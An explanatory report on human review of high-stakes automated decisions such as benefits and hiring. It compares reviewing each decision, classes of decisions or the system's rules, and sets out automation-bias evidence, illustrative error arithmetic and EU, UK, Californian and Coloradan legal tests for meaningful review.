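# Human review of high-stakes automated decisions: reviewing each decision, each class of decisions, or the system's rules and limits

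## What is reviewed, and at which of three points

Human review of automated decisions means that a person examines a decision that software has made about someone and has the power to change it. Governments and companies use software to decide who receives a social benefit, which job applicants get an interview, who gets credit and which treatments a health insurer pays for. The software may be a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts both as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

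Laws often require human involvement in high-stakes automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But this requirement leaves open what the person reviews. One official might read every file before a benefit stops. Another might read two hundred files drawn from last year's cases, and a third might approve the formula without ever opening a file. All three could truthfully say that they reviewed the system's decisions, but they would find different mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that simply adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, so it matters a good deal which of these the person reviews.

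### One decision, from rule to appeal

In this invented example, a benefits agency pays housing support to people on low incomes. Its officials write a decision rule, which here means the written rule, model and threshold that together turn inputs into an outcome. Under this rule, support ends when a household's income in a calendar month passes a limit. Employers then send in payroll data. One claimant is a cleaner who is paid every four weeks, so once a year two paydays fall in the same month. The software adds the two payments together, which puts her over the limit, and outputs "end support". The agency posts a notice. Her support doesn't arrive on the first of the next month, when her rent is due. She appeals, and an official opens her file.

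There are several places along this path for a review checkpoint, a defined point at which a person examines an automated decision, a group of them or the system, with power to change the result. Three kinds of review can occupy them:

- **Per-decision review:** a person examines every individual decision, before or after it takes effect.
- **Class review:** people examine a defined group of decisions, either by selecting which cases need a person or by auditing a sample.
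- **System-boundary review:** people examine and approve the decision rule, the cases it may handle, the actions it may take and the conditions for stopping it.

| Stage | At the invented agency | Review that can sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-writing | Officials set the limit and the way of counting pay | System-boundary review |
| Data | Payroll records arrive | System-boundary review of the permitted sources; class review that sends incomplete files to a person |
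| Output | The software computes "end support" | Per-decision review before effect; class review that sends some outputs to a person |
| Notice | The agency writes to the claimant | Per-decision review, if the agency holds back the effect meanwhile |
| Effect | The payment stops | Per-decision review after the fact; class review of a sample |
| Appeal | The claimant objects | Fresh examination of the contested case |

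Appeals cover only the decisions that people object to, so they fall short of per-decision review. How much a late review can help also depends on how long the agency has before the harm becomes permanent. If an official restores the cleaner's support after her eviction, that corrects her file but doesn't undo the eviction.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) divide the decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. They note that problems often originate outside the model, in its purpose or in its designers' assumptions. Their focus on the whole process comes from English administrative law, where judges mostly review whether the process behind a decision was correct, rather than the decision's merits. They call for targeted records at every stage. Without these, the official who hears the cleaner's appeal can see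 that her income passed the limit but cannot learn why anyone chose to count pay by calendar month.

Organisations can combine the three kinds of review. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes the software Canada's immigration department uses to sort applications for temporary resident visas. The department's impact assessment rated the system's effects as moderate and reversible, a rating that requires peer review, quarterly reviews, human override and a route of recourse. Peer review examines the system, quarterly reviews can cover whole groups of cases, and an override changes the outcome of a single application. According to the assessment, visa officers do not learn the sorting rules or see the system's analysis, which keeps the system from influencing their judgment. But this seems to leave officers badly placed to notice when a rule is wrong, so that work falls to the people who review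 the system.

Reviewing a rule can also determine which decisions people review individually. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on kidneys from deceased donors, proposes that people review each rule before automating decisions under it. They may provisionally keep the rule, return its cases to human decision-makers to consider one organ at a time, or flag it for the opposite action because policy or research has changed. A hypothetical audit marked 2,710 of the 20,181 kidneys under the rules (about 13%) for additional review.

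### In the loop and on the loop

Human review is usually described as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", but people use both terms loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first to separate traditions that give the human different roles. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model.

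Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Someone is *in* the loop (a "gate") when the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is *on* the loop (a "switch") when the process reaches a decision by default and she can prevent, change or override it. If the cleaner's support continues until an official clicks "approve" to end it, the official is in the loop, even if he clicks without reading. If support ends at midnight unless he objects, he is on the loop. The two screens might look almost identical, but if the official falls ill, the first design leaves everyone's payments running and the second stops them all.

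Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for oversight by people on the loop. In synchronous oversight, people can intervene before a particular output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, they review logs or audits and adjust how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory oversight, they set limits in advance. This counts as oversight of a running system, rather than just design, only if people can revisit those limits in light of what the system does.

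These categories run across the three kinds of review and do not simply rename them:

- Per-decision review before effect puts a person in the loop if the decision needs a sign-off, and on the loop if she has only a chance to veto. Reading a day's outputs as a batch before release still counts as synchronous.
- Class review that sends difficult cases to an official puts him in the loop for those cases, and nobody in the loop for the rest. Auditing past cases is asynchronous.
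- System-boundary review is mostly anticipatory.

Baum and Laux's scheme fits less well when an official reviews a single decision after it has taken effect. They treat late intervention as shaping future decisions, but an official who reopens the cleaner's file and pays her what she was owed changes the outcome of her case. The scheme is a little too coarse here for decisions about money, which an agency can pay back.

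*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field study of asynchronous review by eight university tutors. The tutors read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Their feedback could not repair conversations that had already taken place, and the researchers used it only once to update the assistant. The tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. A study of eight people on one course does not support much generalisation, but their doubt follows directly from how the review was set up.

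Baum and Laux also make the stronger claim that oversight is by definition a role on the loop, so having to approve everything does not make a person an overseer. This is partly a choice of words, but it also reflects the risk that an official who is a working part of the process can lose the distance needed to judge it. The official may then develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it.

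Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Baum and Laux are among the co-authors, so the agreement is not independent support. The paper divides the oversight layer into three kinds, with hospital examples. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches results across many patients for signs that the model's performance is drifting, and eventually retrains it. In compliance oversight, an officer uses patient reports to order retraining. The layers describe roles, and one person may fill two. The radiologist, for example, does the diagnostic work with the software and also oversees it.

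Real-time oversight corresponds roughly to per-decision review. Systemic oversight overlaps with both class review and review of the system's rules and limits, since the designer gathers evidence from a class of cases and then acts on the model. Compliance oversight can change the system's limits. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. That reasoning is persuasive for a mistake about one person, but much less so for a mistake that the software will repeat.

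### Isolated and systematic errors

An isolated error comes from the facts or data of one case, while a systematic error comes from the decision rule and recurs in every case of a certain kind. A British programme produced plausible examples of both.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit, and people who have moved abroad are a common source of wrong payments. In 2021 HMRC realised that the Home Office's travel data might identify these people, and it ran a pilot that matched airline data to claimant records, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The National Audit Office counted 23,794 enquiries in the first full rollout, which began in August 2025. In that rollout HMRC suspended the payments of over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must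 apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. That is about a third of the number of enquiries.

The systematic error came from inferring residence from travel records. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that the matching mistook people who had made short trips for people who had left for good. Northern Irish families were especially exposed because many of them use Dublin Airport, across the border. Someone who flies out of Belfast and comes home through Dublin can appear in UK records as having left and never returned. Whether or not an official looked at each file before the money stopped, the same inference had selected it, and that inference would keep selecting families with the same travel pattern until somebody changed it.

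HMRC changed the procedure and said it would check payroll tax records before contacting families. But The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* notes that this check misses people who are self-employed or on benefits, who by its account make up most of the cases. Correcting a rule can therefore still leave a smaller systematic error.

The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* describes a mother recorded as taking a flight. She never checked in for it and was in hospital with sepsis at the time. If somebody mishandled her record, the error is isolated, and a person who looked at her hospital letter could correct it. If the data instead log every booking as a journey, the error is systematic, and everyone who misses a flight is at risk. Her file would look the same in both cases, so an official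 can restore her payments without finding out which explanation is true. This is the main reason correcting cases and correcting rules are separate jobs.

### Accuracy, a hearing and someone who answers

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists corrective, justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles, among others. For decisions about benefits, jobs or medical cover, the most important purposes are to get the decision right, give the person affected a hearing, and make someone answerable for the result.

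In *Osborn v. The Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners, the UK Supreme Court treated better decisions and respect for dignity as separate reasons for fair procedure. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* sets out Lord Reed's reasoning. He accepted that fair procedure tends to produce better decisions because the decision-maker receives and tests the relevant information. But he said it also respects the dignity of people who would otherwise feel a "sense of injustice" at having no say, and helps keep officials' actions in line with the law. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, complains that the American test for how much procedure the state owes someone has often neglected dignity. The reviewer also holds that whoever hears a case must decide it.

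Accountability for the result is a separate matter. Cobbe and colleagues adopt a definition in which an actor gives an account to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the person affected, and the forum can impose consequences.

A design can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the invented agency corrects how it counts four-weekly pay, it spares thousands of people a wrong decision but gives none of them a hearing. If it lets the cleaner explain her case to a patient official who has no authority to depart from the software, she gets to speak to a person but still loses her support. A compulsory signature identifies someone to blame, though that person may have had no realistic chance of spotting the fault. Adding reviewers can even weaken accountability. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of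 diffused responsibility.

### The invented agency's errors

The agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, in ten classes of 10,000, and 5,000 of them are wrong. Of the wrong decisions, 2,000 are isolated errors, spread evenly at 200 per class. The other 3,000 are all in one class and come from a faulty rule that counts two four-weekly paydays as a single month's income. For simplicity, we assume no decision is wrong for both reasons.

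| Illustrative figures | Decisions | Isolated errors | Systematic errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine ordinary classes | 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 2% |
| The class with the faulty rule | 10,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 32% |
| Whole agency | 100,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5% |

A flawless official who read all 90,000 files in the ordinary classes would find 1,800 errors, one for every fifty files. Correcting the faulty rule would prevent 3,000 errors without anyone reading a file, but it would not help the 2,000 people whose cases went wrong for reasons specific to them. At the start of the year, the agency has no such table. It may know from complaints that roughly one decision in twenty is wrong, but the rate would be the same if no rule were faulty and every class had 500 isolated errors.

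## Reviewing each decision: what happens and what reviewers catch

An agency that knows one decision in twenty is wrong, but not which ones, can have an official review every decision. Per-decision review doesn't require the agency to predict where the errors are. It also guarantees that a person will look at every claimant's case, while the other kinds of review guarantee this for only some claimants or for none.

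### The case for reading every file

A rule considers only the facts its writers thought to include, but a person reading a file may notice others. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being", in the words of the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, looked into the result. An official like that can correct an isolated error without knowing how the software works.

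Some writers go further and argue that decision-makers owe each person an individual judgement, rather than a generalisation from similar people who came before. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects this idea to Aristotle's remark that general terms cannot settle everything about human behaviour. A human reviewer may be able to judge people individually by considering information the algorithm leaves out, or mitigating circumstances it cannot weigh.

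Members of the public give similar reasons. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) surveyed people about four kinds of decision, including hiring and mortgages. Respondents valued human decision-makers' ability to recognise grey areas, judge interpersonal skills and show compassion. An official with a long queue of cases may not live up to these hopes.

According to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), whether a rule respects the right to be an exception depends on three factors: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. On this account, human review seems to be one way of respecting the right, but perhaps not the only one.

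### Does anyone have a right to a human decision?

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tests four possible grounds for a general right of this kind and concludes that none of them supports it. The grounds are accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of reasoning the state owes, and wider effects on society. European data protection law contains a version of the right.

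He argues that when a person and a machine-learning tool can do the same task, the tool will often make fewer mistakes overall. His shorter version of the argument in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, adds that human review of even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes, a finding he traces to a 1954 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He also does not accept that a human decision necessarily shows more respect, since a hurried official who sizes up a claimant, and perhaps dislikes her, may treat her with less dignity than an impersonal machine would.

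Huq's most striking case is Michigan's MiDAS system, which handled unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015, the software flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, roughly 85% of them wrongly. When officials worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false, which Huq considers not much better than flipping a coin. But that is still about half the software's error rate, a difference that matters because Michigan imposed large financial penalties for fraud. These figures do not come from an experiment, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the claims rather than the officials' work.

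Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which regulators would enforce mainly through audits. He would not use machines for morally charged judgements or for tasks where there is nothing suitable to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* says he prefers better machines to human substitutes, at least unless machine errors turn out to be impossible to remedy in a way that human errors are not.

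Solove and Matsumi (2024), writing in the Fordham Law Review, reply that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to take into account. They add that relying heavily on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. But they also say that people often review algorithmic output badly. Their argument therefore supports having a person make the decision more than having a person check an algorithm's decision.

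Much of Huq's criticism concerns appeals. He points out that better-off families are more likely to contest a poor exam grade, so appeals may leave errors uncorrected for people with fewer resources. This objection doesn't apply to an agency that reviews every decision, because nobody has to request a review. Good calibration also doesn't help the invented agency's 2,000 claimants with isolated errors.

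Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often reviewers correct wrong decisions without changing right ones. Someone who thinks the state owes people a hearing might accept a few extra errors to provide one, but an official who glances at a file for fifteen seconds has not really given anyone a hearing.

### From the queue to the record

Suppose the invented agency reviews every decision before it takes effect, including the output "end support" in the cleaner's file. At 12 minutes a file, 100,000 files take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for twelve or thirteen officials at 1,600 hours each. The 12 minutes is illustrative, but real checks take a similar order of time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) draws on a US state that checked food benefit decisions before paying out. Experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes when they looked only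 at income, and a broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. If the queue grows, the agency can hire more officials, make people wait for decisions or spend less time on each file, which is the cheapest option.

The official reviewing the cleaner's case can find only what is in the file. If payroll data arrive as a single monthly total, she cannot see the two paydays, however carefully she looks. Chohlas-Wood assumes that software reading case documents cannot detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the documents are unlikely to contain any trace of it. A person who reads only those documents seems unlikely to do better. The state auditors who measure errors in food benefits interview participants again and collect new information, but that takes much more work than reviewing a file.

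The agency must also choose whether to show the official the software's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, explains how showing it weakens the review. If the software's mistakes and the official's mistakes were unrelated, the chance of an error getting past both would be the product of their separate error rates. When the same cases are hard for both, a positive covariance adds to that chance. An official who reads the software's output before forming a view is no longer an independent check, so the two together protect people less well than their separate error rates suggest.

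An agency that withholds the output, as Canada's immigration department does, gets a more independent judgement, but its officials must work out every case from scratch. An intermediate option is to show officials a particular discrepancy to check. In his simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumes, without having measured it, that checking one such flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an unguided check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Explanations of the output are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

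The official's judgement then depends on what the agency has asked her to decide. If she checks only whether the software applied the rule correctly, she will pass the cleaner's file and the other 2,999 files with the payday error. She can catch the error only if she asks whether the household's income is really over the limit.

A reviewer who sees a problem also needs the power to act on it. The EDPS warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide, or an adequate way to override the system. Small obstacles may matter too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. Some workers, chosen at random, had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures overall. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer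 correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly differed (68% with the requirement and 66% without).

In the last step, the official records her decision. If she notes only "approved" or "changed", the agency can count her decisions but cannot learn from them. If officials catch just 10% of the payday errors, they still make 300 corrections with the same cause, and a field for the reason would probably lead someone to the faulty rule. Without that field, those 300 people get their support back, but the rule keeps producing the same mistake.

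### How many errors are left

Two rates determine how much full review achieves. The catch rate is the share of wrong automated decisions that a reviewer puts right. A false correction is a right automated decision that the reviewer changes to a wrong one. Together they give:

errors left = errors × (1 − catch rate) + right decisions × false-correction rate

Reviewers catch isolated and systematic errors at different rates, so the agency should apply the first term to each kind separately. In the table, the weaker group of reviewers catches 50% of isolated errors and 10% of systematic ones, while the stronger group catches 80% and 60%. Both groups wrongly change 0.5% of the 95,000 correct decisions.

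| Illustrative figures | No review | Weaker reviewers | Stronger reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated errors left | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Systematic errors left | 3,000 | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| New errors from false corrections | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Total errors left | 5,000 | 4,175 | 2,075 |
| Staff hours per error removed, net | – | 24 | 7 |

Both groups spend 20,000 hours. This is probably generous to the stronger reviewers, who might well need more than 12 minutes a file.

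Even a false-correction rate of 0.5% matters, because it applies to the nineteen in twenty decisions that were already correct. The weaker reviewers fix 1,300 wrong decisions but introduce 475 new errors. If their false-correction rate rose to about 1.4%, they would add as many errors as they removed, and the agency would have paid for 20,000 hours of work without improving accuracy.

The margin is even smaller in an ordinary class, which has 200 isolated errors among 10,000 decisions. The weaker reviewers catch 100 of them and create 49 new errors, a net reduction of 51 errors for 2,000 hours of work, or about 39 hours per error removed. That time may be justified when the error would make someone lose her home, but it is a lot of work to fix a small underpayment that the agency can correct next month.

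### What experiments have found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) describes human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms. Earlier research had given reasons to doubt that such oversight works. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Even when shown a risk score, the workers predicted less accurately than the score alone.

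Experiments on automation bias usually give people deliberately wrong output and measure how much it worsens their judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

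Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received some suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors.

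Patel, in the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, says that the errors affected three of the six cases and that scores averaged 73.3% with the flawed advice and 84.9% with the sound advice. He puts the reduction at 14 percentage points, but the averages differ by 11.6, so his figure may include a statistical adjustment. Both figures cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases they affected, scores on those cases must have fallen by roughly twice as much.

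Other results are more favourable to reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on work that fitted their jobs, and where such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. It is therefore risky to predict how benefits officials will behave from studies of online workers. But doing familiar work does not always prevent the bias, since the radiologists were experts reading mammograms.

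How hard an error is to see may affect whether it is caught as much as who reviews it. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% accepted a correct answer that depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Each of these rates is based on very few items, since the researchers scored only seven figures, four of them wrong, but the gap is large.

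The parallel with isolated and systematic errors is imperfect. In the experiment, the rules were right and the AI's figures broke them, so a careful reader could find the error by studying the rules. At the invented agency, the rule is wrong, and an official who studies it carefully will find that the software followed it. The agency should not expect a higher catch rate than the experiment's 31% unless it tells its officials to look beyond the rule.

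Errors are harder to catch when they are rare, and these experiments mostly don't test this. After the opening set, 30% of the mammogram suggestions were wrong, and half the physicians' cases in the flawed-advice group had errors. By contrast, an official reviewing the agency's ordinary classes would read fifty files for each wrong decision. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, in which people who received direct answers came to rely on the system more over a run of helpful output. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

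Checking less when errors are rare can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when it is worth checking every line of a draft. In one test, an AI model reviewed financial figures in drafts by another AI. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check, which took 27 minutes, was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. Officials face the same trade-off, although the test is not evidence about how people behave. But a missed error usually harms the claimant rather than the official, so an official who is trying to save her own time may check less than she should.

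There is less evidence on time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people stick more closely to a machine's initial suggestion when they have little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was about how participants experienced the work, so we can learn little from it about how many errors they missed.

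Asking reviewers to judge before they see the output ought to help, for the reason Ghanem gives, and one recent experiment is consistent with that. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before an AI's advice contradicted it. Members of the general public switched to the AI's wrong answer, which the researchers counted as automation bias, in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both rates are far below the drop among the radiologists, but the tasks and measures differed. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same advice before or after making their own judgment.

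There is also good evidence that people catch errors in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call itself to compare with the score. The official in the cleaner's case would need something equivalent, such as the individual payslips or a phone call to the cleaner.

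### Measuring a reviewer

An agency can measure what share of errors its own officials catch, which it cannot infer from the catch rates of radiologists or online workers. The most direct way is to put files with known mistakes into the ordinary queue and count how many the officials correct. The files should be copied or invented, so that no real claimant loses money if an official misses a mistake. They should also be rare enough that officials don't become unusually alert.

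Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on AI systems rather than people, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. An agency that plants only visible mistakes would not find out whether its officials overlook missing documents.

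Litvak did not measure false positives, and an agency should, by including files that the software decided correctly and counting how many the officials wrongly change. This takes many files because, at a false-correction rate of 0.5%, 200 correct decisions would produce one false correction on average, far too few to distinguish 0.5% from the 1.4% at which the weaker reviewers stop being useful. Catch rates are easier to estimate. An official who finds 25 of 50 planted errors has a catch rate of roughly 36% to 64%, allowing for chance.

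Planted errors also have to resemble the machine's own. To test for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the actual rate of errors that the machine makes and the reviewer misses by the rate we would expect if the two failed independently. Suppose the invented agency plants only isolated errors and the weaker reviewers miss half of them. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and the failures are independent, we would expect 2,500 of the 100,000 decisions (2.5%) to be errors that reviewers miss. But the number is 3,700, because the same reviewers miss nearly all the payday errors. The ratio is therefore 1.48, where 1 would indicate independence. To avoid overestimating how many errors its reviewers catch, the agency would have to plant some files in which the software had correctly applied a bad rule.

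Time per file is easier to collect but less informative. Officials who approve files in 15 seconds can't be doing a proper check that takes 12 minutes, but longer times alone are little evidence of effective review. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, slower workers did catch more errors, but they also made more false corrections.

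The override rate, the share of decisions that officials change, is probably the easiest figure to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose officials override 1% of decisions in an ordinary class. They might be checking excellent software carefully, checking poor software carelessly, or noticing errors but leaving them to avoid the paperwork. To tell these apart, the agency needs to know how often the software is wrong, which it can estimate by deciding a random sample of cases from scratch. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, the officials have caught at most half of the errors, and fewer if some of their overrides were mistakes.

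Dividing the override rate by the error rate therefore gives a limit on how high the catch rate can be. Across the whole agency, the weaker reviewers override 1,775 decisions, or about 1.8%, against an error rate of 5%. Their catch rate can therefore be at most about 36%, and it is actually 26%. An override rate that matches the error rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing good work either. An official who overrode 5,000 decisions at random would match it exactly, but would correct about 250 errors and create about 4,750 new ones, raising the total from 5,000 with the software alone to 9,500.

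## When the law treats a human review as real

The main legal tests of human review cover what the reviewer may change, what she knows and what she looks at. None sets a minimum share of errors she must catch. In the EU, the UK and California, real human involvement takes a decision outside the special rules on automated decisions. In Colorado, an organisation may still have to follow the state's own rules on automated decisions even if a person reviews every output.

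### Where a real reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

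Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if an official takes a real part in the decision to end the cleaner's support, although the rest of the GDPR does. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, said that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid by treating a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders draw strongly on it.

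The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking the ban on fully automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or for customer reviews that were too low, and closed the accounts permanently if the reviews stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

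The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. Because the authority found that no person took part in these decisions, the case offers little guidance on how much review would have been enough. But it suggests that a suspension can be serious enough for Article 22 even when the company can lift it later.

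Under UK law, a decision counts as solely automated if no person has had a "meaningful" part in it. Sections that Parliament added to the *Data Protection Act 2018* in 2025 set this test for the police and other law-enforcement bodies, and Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR set the same test for other organisations. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The government can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

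Since the reform, an organisation can usually take a significant decision with no person involved, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. But it must then tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police forces can skip these safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to an investigation, if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Reconsidering it might correct a mistake, but someone who doesn't know about the decision has no chance to be heard.

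California's privacy regulations apply a similar test to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with "any other information that is relevant", and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis (quoted in Taft, Stettinius & Hollister, *Reminder*, 2026).

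A business that meets all three conditions doesn't have to notify people before using the tool, explain on request how the tool processed their data, or offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. The regulations cover jobs, credit, housing, education and health care, but not public benefits, and they exempt many smaller companies.

### What this design rewards

These laws give an organisation a reason to have a person review every decision. Unless the test for a real review is strict, they also give it a reason to rush those reviews. The invented agency needs 20,000 staff hours for a full review, but only about 417 at 15 seconds a file. If either kind of review exempted its decisions from the rules, an agency short of money would have a strong reason to choose the faster one.

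Even a genuine review can qualify for the exemption and still miss the agency's largest mistake. The weaker reviewers in the earlier calculation might understand the output, read the rest of the file and have full authority to change the result. They would seem to meet California's three conditions, yet they miss 90% of the payday errors. An agency that automated every decision but had experts test the decision rule every month might find the payday fault within weeks, yet its decisions would still be solely automated.

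California makes one exception based on evidence about the tool itself. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal for a hiring or admissions tool used solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This gives employers a reason to test the tool as well as supervise its use.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

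Colorado also defines meaningful review, but for a different purpose. The wording below comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) as the Senate amended it on 6 May, shortly before the governor signed the Act. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes the same core requirements in the signed Act, which are that reviewers must be trained, have authority to override the output and not defer to it.

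| Element | EU guidelines | UK statute | California regulations | Colorado bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Not specified | Can make or change the decision | Can approve, modify or override the decision |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Not specified | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Has training, and can find out the output's intended use, limits, inputs and main factors |
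| Other information | All relevant data | Not specified | Any other relevant information | Relevant, available primary evidence |
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Independence | More than a token gesture | Extent of profiling counts | Decides on her own analysis | Does not default to the output |

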